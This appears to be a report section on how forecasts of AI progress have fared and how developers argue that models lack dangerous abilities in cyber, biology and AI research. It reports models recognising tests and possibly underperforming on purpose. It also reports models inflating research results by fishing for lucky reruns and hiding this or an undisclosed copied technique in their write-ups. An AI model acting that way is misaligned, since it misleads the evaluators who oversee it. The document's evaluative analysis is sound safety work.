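| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

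These forecasts were far more accurate than those from 2021, and one of the five errors was in the opposite direction. The respondents were unusual. Most were early in their careers and had come to the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines soon forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later, though one might have guessed that they would consistently overestimate progress.

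Cybench is the exception. Epoch AI found from the respondents' written reasons that some had ignored the existing trend and argued from how hard the tasks seemed, which is similar to the reasoning in benchmark papers. Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

Other forecasts for 2025 expected much faster progress than occurred. The median of 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, about 25 points above the result. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and none of OpenAI's models solved one that year. McLau's Brier score for this forecast is 0.36.

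The best-known forecast of very rapid progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research within a few years. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts actual progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when different categories of prediction are combined, and at 75% when individual predictions are averaged. The group also notes that OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In April 2026 a separate count, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, rated 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable.

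### Forecasts for 2026

In 2026 forecasts again mostly underestimated the pace of progress, especially in mathematics. Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, made ten predictions in mid-January. She gave five of them about an 80% chance of coming true by December and the other five about 20%. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

One of her 80% predictions was that AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and in July several systems got perfect scores. She had given a 20% chance to AI writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. By August she thought this had happened "in spirit", since AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, though it might not have been able to write up the results well enough. AI was still nowhere near organising a wedding for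 100 guests, which she had also given a 20% chance. It was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party, which she had given an 80% chance. She estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but warned that tasks which are easy to specify, and so easy to forecast, tend to be easier for AI.

Larger panels also forecast slow progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked what length of software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began.

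The institute's standing panel consists of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. The median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

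In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. That November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in a language that computers can check. Independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

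If we count either result, the panel's 10% scores 0.81, more than twice as bad as McLau's 0.36 for being too early. Some of the low answers had little to do with AI's abilities. The prize's rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and several panelists thought this nearly ruled out the earlier dates. But according to LEAP, others argued that language models could not do it at all, writing that it would take "entirely new architectures" or that pattern matching doesn't extend to deep creativity. Benchmark papers make the same kind of prediction about AI's limits, but the panelists also had to give a probability and a date.

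## How developers argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Before a company releases a model, it has to judge whether somebody could use it to cause serious harm. The simplest argument for safety is an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause the harm even if nobody restricted it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare this to explaining why a robber will not steal a diamond. It is enough to say that the robber is an infant, but if the robber is an adult, the owner needs another reason to believe the diamond is safe, such as a jail or the robber's good character.

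A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observed that AI developers were already relying largely on inability arguments, which claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, though often without stating them explicitly.

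### From a feared harm to a test score

Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for arguing that a model does not make serious cyberattacks much more likely. Adding a safety margin at the end, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, gives the argument seven steps.

1. The developer names a harm, including who would cause it and what they would attack. In the template's main example, a person without technical training uses the model against critical national infrastructure.
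2. It works out which abilities the attack requires, here finding a weakness in software and exploiting it.
3. It chooses proxy tasks, which are safe tests that stand in for those abilities. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden string from a practice system, so a program can mark the result.
4. It sets a threshold, ideally by testing people. If security apprentices do much better than untrained people with a search engine, the developer can tell which scores would amount to real help.
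5. It elicits the model's best performance with better prompts, tools and fine-tuning.
6. It shows that even then the model does not bring an untrained person up to the apprentices' level.
7. It leaves a margin, so that modest improvements after release would not make the model dangerous.

Clymer and colleagues limit the claim to a deployment window, a stated period after which the developer has to make the case again. They suggest using easier versions of the proxy tasks to measure how far a model is from having the dangerous ability, because a model that fails even those is further away than one that fails only the hardest.

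The argument's conclusion depends on every step. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as true or false, but suggest that probabilities would be more informative. If an argument needs six independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is 0.95^6, or about 74%. The remaining 26% is the chance that at least one claim is false, not the chance of a catastrophe.

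Clymer and colleagues rate this kind of argument as practical and potentially very strong, but expect it to stop working as AI improves. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities too.

### The argument in current safety policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI can therefore still argue that a model is below the Critical level after it has reached High.

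In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with three models in July, OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and argued only that they were below Critical. One way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI set Sol, the most capable of the three, to work on widely used, hardened software for days at a time. Sol found credible weaknesses and got partway to exploiting some, but never completed a working attack. OpenAI concluded that the two smaller models were also below Critical because they had done worse on related tests.

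Sol mainly lacked judgement about which leads to pursue. An expert working with the model could supply some of that judgement, so the result is much better evidence about what Sol can do alone than about what a skilled person could do with it. OpenAI's definition of Critical concerns what a model can do alone, and its safeguards for High models have to deal with what skilled people could do with a model's help.

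The security firm Irregular also tested Sol on finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products. Sol solved 5 of 44 easy challenges, 10 of 77 medium ones, 4 of 67 hard ones and none of the 9 "elite" ones. A model with a 28% chance of solving each elite challenge would still fail all 9 about one time in twenty, so this result alone doesn't rule out a substantial ability.

By November, the inability argument covered fewer cases. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and rated Astra High in AI self-improvement. The remaining inability arguments concerned the Critical level in biology and self-improvement, and the self-improvement rating of Sol, the smaller model.

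Anthropic began with a similar system of fixed levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead calls for developers to make a strong argument at each threshold, and says that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed one. For the risk that a model sabotages its developer's work, the argument may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably have to add monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how the model tends to behave.

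In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI that can do AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. So it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, without waiting until it could no longer argue that the model lacked the ability.

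Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework also defines dangerous levels of ability, and adds early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one.

### When the proxy task misleads

Goemans and colleagues advise developers to start by testing whether a model can carry out the least sophisticated ways of causing harm. If it can't, they reason, it probably can't manage harder ones either. This inference works for people, whose abilities tend to come in a familiar order, but it is less reliable for AI. In summer 2026, several systems got perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad while it was still unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. A model could likewise fail a beginner's task in some field and succeed at one that people find much harder.

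A developer's choice of tasks can also lower a model's score. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on, and recommend outside review. The choice can lower scores even when the developer doesn't intend it to. By July 2026, OpenAI's models had solved most of its original capture-the-flag challenges, so it replaced them with 63 that an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, had rarely solved. This is adversarial filtering, as in HellaSwag. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on the new set. The filtering did no harm here, because OpenAI was not using the set to argue that a model lacked an ability. But if it had tested GPT-5.3 Codex on those challenges, the low score would have resulted largely from how they were selected.

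Some thresholds rest on expert opinion rather than on tests of people. For one biology task, OpenAI set the threshold at 30% after surveying 20 independent experts and consulting its own specialists. It reasoned that biological experiments take many steps, so a low success rate at one step holds back the whole project. That is plausible, but it also means that danger could rise quickly, as scores on multi-step mathematics problems do, once models improve at the individual steps.

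Other tests have no threshold yet. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI on a simulation that measures how much laboratory work Astra can do unaided. OpenAI had not decided what result would be concerning, so no score could yet support a claim that Astra lacks the ability. In another exercise, two experts in pandemic science found Astra weak at coming up with new biological threats. They used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge at an early stage. Their finding is useful evidence for that scenario but much weaker evidence about a determined user with expertise.

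### How much better elicitation adds

Gringras and Salahshoor write that a claim about a model's ability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" unless it comes with a description of how the testers drew that ability out. Many researchers have measured how much the configuration affects scores. The table compares scores before and after a change that did not require training a new model from scratch.

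| What changed | Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked steps in the prompt's examples | PaLM, school word problems (GSM8K) | 18% | 57% |
| Further training on mathematical text | PaLM, competition mathematics (MATH) | 8.8% | 33.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | DeepSeek-V3's base model, AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 71.0% |
| High instead of low elicitation effort | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 33% | 62.2% |
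| A loop that checks and revises answers | Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% |

The Claude figures come from a 2025 forecasting paper that *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites. The gains range from 23 to 55 points, but they are not a fair sample because researchers are more likely to publish a large gain than a small one. They also come from ordinary tasks, and gains on dangerous tasks may differ.

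*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the most recent measurement, tested harnesses that AI models wrote for OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-mini. On one of two coding platforms, a harness that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points, and harnesses by stronger models raised it by 31. If this holds more widely, the release of a new model can weaken an argument that an old model lacks an ability, because users can ask the new model to write a better harness for the old one.

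Fine-tuning is the most demanding check Clymer and colleagues propose. Evaluators train the model on demonstrations of people doing the proxy task. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability, at least by the methods demonstrated. Clymer and colleagues also suggest trying reinforcement learning, but regard its failure as weaker evidence because it can only strengthen successes the model happens to produce. They wrote before reasoning models arrived. DeepSeek's 55-point gain involved no demonstrations of good reasoning, so an evaluator who used only demonstrations could have badly underestimated that model.

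Testers often lack the time for thorough elicitation, while users have much longer to experiment. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the harness for two of the models in its study of task length, and less on the others. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how short an outside test can be. The group, which studies biological risks, got access to the model on October 26, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13.

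In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which had been public for more than two years. Anthropic judged that the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low, and it began tracking such gaps systematically.

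Published policies can be vague about how much elicitation is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 75% for its argument that its elicitation matches what attackers could do. That developer promises effort in line with likely attackers' resources, but does not say what those resources are or how much computation it uses for fine-tuning.

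METR treats its results as lower bounds on what a model can do, because better elicitation could only raise them. OpenAI instead tests dangerous abilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". METR's description is more accurate. Maximum effort gives a high score for a particular harness, but the choice of harness can matter more than the effort. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 100% with another.

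### Margins for later improvement

Goemans and colleagues recommend watching public leaderboards for new ways to improve models. They acknowledge that some people will keep their improvements secret, and that a government might have better training data than the evaluators. They rely mainly on a conservative threshold to protect against both.

A rough calculation shows how low the limit on a model's test score might need to be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's improvement from 33% to 62.2% multiplied its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 3.3. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do a task half the time, and later elicitation multiplies its odds by the same factor. The model would have to score under 23% in the original test to stay below 50%. If its odds rose as much as PaLM's did with written steps, the limit would be 14%. A developer that has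 already elicited well should need a smaller margin, but it cannot measure the effect of techniques that nobody has invented yet.

Margins also have to allow for training. Anthropic's earlier policy mentioned a buffer for a sixfold scale-up. In its 2024 review, the company said it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, because its techniques could not predict abilities that confidently. It relied on rough predictions instead, and considered the risk of doing so minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Better algorithms alone would use up even a well-established sixfold buffer in about a year by the *Rosetta Stone* paper's central estimate, or in about five months by MIRI's highest estimate.

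### Tests that a model can recognise

A test may also be misleading if the model recognises it and behaves differently than it would in normal use. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found more signs of recognising evaluations in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, which he says was already highly aware of them. Anthropic offers no guarantees in its policy about a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". A sufficiently capable model might even underperform on purpose, which would undermine the developer's argument that it lacks an ability, even if the tasks were well chosen.

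Recognising a test does not necessarily lower a model's score. GPT-6.2 Astra was still rated Critical in cybersecurity, so whatever it recognised did not hide that ability. Test recognition mainly makes low scores harder to interpret. A high score shows that a model can do the task, provided the answers had not leaked, but a low score could also mean that the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

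### What carries over from benchmark papers

An inability argument covers one existing model for a stated period, so it is much narrower than a limit prediction, which is about what future methods will achieve. It is closest to the weakest of the four claims described at the start, that present models fail. The developer does not have to guess whether the next advance will count as a new algorithm. OpenAI's July claim about GPT-5.6, for example, was not refuted when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a different model Critical less than eight weeks later.

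Several weaknesses of benchmark papers therefore matter less here, but others carry over.

| Problem in benchmark papers | Effect on inability arguments |
|---|---|
| Extending a trend far beyond the data | Small, unless the developer uses a trend to set the margin |
| Testing outdated models | Small, because developers test the model they plan to release |
| No deadline | Small if the developer states a period and repeats the tests |
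| Leaked questions | They make the model look more able, which errs towards caution |
| Weak elicitation | Carries over fully |
| Choosing tasks that models fail | Carries over, with commercial pressure added |
| Scores that stay low and then jump | Carries over, because a low score may be a small margin |

Researchers who introduce a benchmark benefit when models do poorly on it, and a developer that wants to release a model benefits when the model fails a test of dangerous abilities. Both therefore have a reason to stop investigating once they get a low score. Mistakes are more serious in the developer's case because they could lead to the release of a dangerous model, whereas a mistaken prediction about AI's limits mostly embarrasses the researchers who made it.

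Developers also do more to guard against the error. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of Astra without biological safeguards, so that testers would not mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Few benchmark researchers have such access or can run a model for days on one problem. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched an inability argument for current systems but did not claim that it would be sufficient or even sound. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and current practice is far from that standard.

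If most predictions of AI's limits failed because of later models, those failures are weak evidence about whether a careful test of an existing model gives the right answer. For example, GPT-2 could not do competition mathematics in 2021. Minerva later scored above 40% on it because Google built a much larger model and trained it on different text, and that score is not evidence that GPT-2 had a hidden ability.

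The objection is right about GPT-2, but in other cases the missing method worked on existing models. Without retraining, a change of prompt let PaLM and Codex beat the average human rater on many BIG-Bench Hard tasks. An argument from their earlier scores that they lacked these abilities would have been wrong. Failed predictions of AI's limits are therefore weak evidence against an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability when the model is far below the threshold, and stronger evidence when the gap is no larger than the gains that prompts, tools and fine-tuning have produced before.

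The distinction also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can test it again when a new technique appears, and restrict it if necessary. Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively take an openly released model offline, because others can copy and share it. The developer's inability argument then has to cover every technique that anyone finds later, which makes it a limit prediction about that model.

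## How claims about dangerous abilities have fared

Since at least 2023, AI developers and outside researchers have published claims that models lack particular dangerous abilities, so the older claims have had time to fail. A claim may have been false when it was published because an existing model already had the ability, it may have been true until later models gained the ability, or it may still be true.

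People outside the AI companies mostly read a finding about a named model as a claim about AI in general at the time, and that broader claim is the one worth checking. Its lifetime runs until the first published evidence against it. This is an upper limit, because a model may have an ability for months before anybody publishes a test of it.

### Two biology studies from January 2024

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published an experiment on whether language models help people plan a biological attack. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do with a model than with the internet alone.

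*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report for the research institute RAND, describes an exercise in which 15 groups of three people played attackers planning such an attack. Some groups had only the internet, and others also had a language model. The quality of their plans did not differ significantly. However, the models were public ones that sometimes refused to answer, so the result partly reflects their safeguards as well as their ability.

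OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) avoided part of this problem by giving its expert participants a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4. Outside specialists marked the written answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model. Access raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", which was not large enough to be conclusive.

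The data are too weak to support the words "at most". With 25 experts in each group, the standard error of the difference is 0.28 times the standard deviation of the scores. If that standard deviation were 2 points, the 95% interval for the experts' gain would run from about −0.2 to 2.0 points, and a gain of 2 points out of 10 would be more than mild. OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects. It also listed conditions that may have limited the model's performance: participants had five hours, worked alone, and used GPT-4 without browsing or other tools.

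Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that neither study was conclusive and that both were more useful for designing better research, which seems right. The findings were probably true, because nothing published since suggests that the 2023 models gave attackers a lot of help. But the studies were too small to establish that the help was small, so anyone who drew that conclusion from them was relying partly on luck.

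### Stronger safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025, 16 months after the two studies, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. Anthropic had not shown that the model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for earlier models. The next month, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level of its own framework. OpenAI said it did not think it "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. By July 2026, it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as High in biology and chemistry.

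These decisions do not refute the 2024 studies, because the companies changed who had the burden of proof. In early 2024, a developer could release a model if tests had not shown much uplift. From mid-2025, companies required safeguards if they could not make a convincing case against uplift, even when no one had demonstrated it.

The change came partly because models had become very good at written questions about laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test asks how to solve problems in virology experiments. In results published in April 2025, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

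For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters predicted when AI would reach various levels of ability, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect AI to match that team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

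Of the biology claims, this one comes closest to having been false when it was made. OpenAI had previewed o3 in December 2024, so a model with the ability may already have existed, untested on virology, while experts were still predicting that it was five or more years away.

The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the test. AI had already matched the top team, so the experts' answers implied a yearly risk of 1.5%.

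### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on carrying out experiments, as opposed to answering questions about them, points the other way. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run for the nonprofit Active Site from June to August 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of tasks that stood in for making a virus. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or were short.

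Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Because so few people finished, the result is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

People with models did slightly better on more detailed measures. At growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without models, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, but it uses much more of the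 data than the number of people who finished.

Over the eight weeks, the participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known. The forecasters expected much more uplift than there was.

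| Who predicted | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents (77) | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast was that 27% of the people with models would finish, or about 21 of the 77. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate for both groups, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The differences between the groups of forecasters could, however, be due to chance.

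In one survey, experts greatly underestimated how soon a model would match top virologists on a test, while in the other they overestimated how much models of about that standard would help a beginner in a laboratory. After seeing the trial's result, the median respondent lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The surveys had different participants and defined an outbreak slightly differently, but 0.2% is far below the 1.5% that the earlier panel had associated with the test score. A benchmark can lead people to overestimate or underestimate AI, whether they worry about its dangerous abilities or predict its limits.

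### Why the models did not help

One explanation for the trial's result is that the work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing the work and that written advice cannot replace. If that was the main obstacle, better models would not help much. The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice, which later models could correct.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at one step that needed no manual skill, choosing the right materials for a task. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 participants with access to models as choosing correctly. But many had requested a mix of right and wrong materials, and 27 of the 60 ended up using wrong ones. Another four used the wrong method. That left 29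 who could have succeeded, and 12 did.

Of those who had chosen correctly, about 21% then succeeded at the manual work on the original count, and 41% on the new one. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at the manual work, so the rest would probably have succeeded less than 41% of the time even if they had chosen correctly. Still, much of the failure came from the computer-based step. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 handle badly written questions better and no longer make several of the mistakes the researchers found.

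Models have clearly helped novices with computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the percentages is about 3.4. The exception was a test of long written answers about virology, on which people scored 0.53 with models and 0.58 without them.

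There is less evidence about trained biologists, who have less to learn but would be more dangerous. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, PhD-level biologists with a model scored 0.64 on a written planning exercise and those without one scored 0.37, a significant difference. None of their plans was fully workable.

The broad claim that models add little to written biology work was out of date by February 2026 at the latest, 25 months after the RAND and OpenAI studies. The claim about laboratory work has not been refuted. It is also unusually well worded, because Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in their title and called for more physical trials as models improve. In September 2026, Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* described a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory. This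 suggests that the gap has not closed for professionals either.

Nobody has published a repeat of the trial, so it is unknown whether the result would be the same for novices with 2026 models. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected 7% of people with models to finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before the reanalysis and may have adjusted too far, as people often do after a surprise.

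### Hacking

Claims about hacking are more clearly out of date. OpenAI's GPT-4 report stated in March 2023 that the model was no better than existing tools at exploiting weaknesses in software, and worse at finding new ones. That December, *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, reported that the stronger models solved various entry-level capture-the-flag challenges, but that all the models struggled with those that needed longer exploration and planning.

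Both statements were probably true of the models they described, and the second identified the weakness quite precisely. But developers were about to work on that weakness for other reasons. Longer reasoning and better software agents help with any task that takes many steps, dangerous or not, so developers could make a model better at hacking without training it to hack.

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised two years of tests. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and about half by 2025. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience. Epoch AI's figures for Cybench show a similar rise over 2025. On this evidence, the statement about longer challenges held true for at most 24 months.

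*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its 2025 models, is a good example of how to make such a claim. It concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of the company's Critical Capability Levels, its name for levels of dangerous ability. But it also reported a significant increase in cyber ability over earlier models, and said that Google had responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Unlike the 2023 report, it showed which way the models' abilities were moving, which readers need to know to judge how long the claim will remain true.

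It is harder to say when the statement about GPT-4 stopped being true of OpenAI's best models, because a tool can be useful for one kind of weakness and useless for another. It held for at most 40 months, because by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had found credible weaknesses in well-defended software without human help. OpenAI's next claim, that Sol was below the Critical level, was true of the company's best model for less than eight weeks, until Astra reached that level.

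### Acting alone

Google's 2023 report also covered self-proliferation, the ability of an AI agent to acquire resources and improve or copy itself without human help. Agents built on the first Gemini models were not close to succeeding on most of the tasks. The UK institute later reported that success rates on its own self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, so after about two years "not close" no longer fairly described the best models. The two sets of tests differ, however, and both break the problem into simplified parts, so a 60% success rate does not mean that a model could escape and survive.

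METR's task length is a more general measure. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), task length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

In March 2025, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's task length at about 50 minutes and found that task length was doubling about every seven months, though it noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. Opus 4.6 came out a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Twelve months of the seven-month trend gives 50 × 2^(12/7) minutes, or 2.7 hours, which is less than a quarter of Opus 4.6's actual result. Even doubling every four months would have given only 6.7 hours. A developer that used the published trend to decide when to repeat its tests would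 have waited too long.

The measure has since become less dependable. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it processed the runs. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those abilities "are getting harder to measure". This weakens inability arguments, because a developer may lose its evidence that a model is below a threshold before the model has crossed it.

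### Automating AI research

AI that can do AI research is dangerous mainly because it could lead to rapid improvement in AI that people cannot follow or control. Some careful predictions about this ability have held up.

In interviews for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), AI researchers predicted that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and that near-term progress would centre on coding. Most also said that a model that could solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly speed up AI research.

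More than two years later, both parts of this claim look right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR itself said much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

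AI has done much worse on tests of original research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) asked two models to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. It compared their results with a technique that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no useful improvement.

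Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns. An evaluator who trusted the write-ups would have concluded that AI could already do the work. Evaluators of dangerous abilities usually worry about the opposite problem, that a model will hide what it can do.

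Two newer models had probably seen the human paper during training, but neither matched its result. GPT-6 Astra got the best model score by rebuilding part of the published technique without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the technique and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain obstacles, which slightly complicates the researchers' 2024 prediction.

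Their study used only one human technique, which could have been unusually hard for the models, but other results from 2026 agree with their findings. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected the results. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on tasks taken from its work.

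These findings are more compatible with METR's estimate than they seem. A company can double its pace by giving its researchers very fast engineers, even if those engineers have no good ideas of their own. AI can therefore speed up AI research even if it cannot yet do that research by itself, so this limit is little reassurance to someone worried about the speedup.

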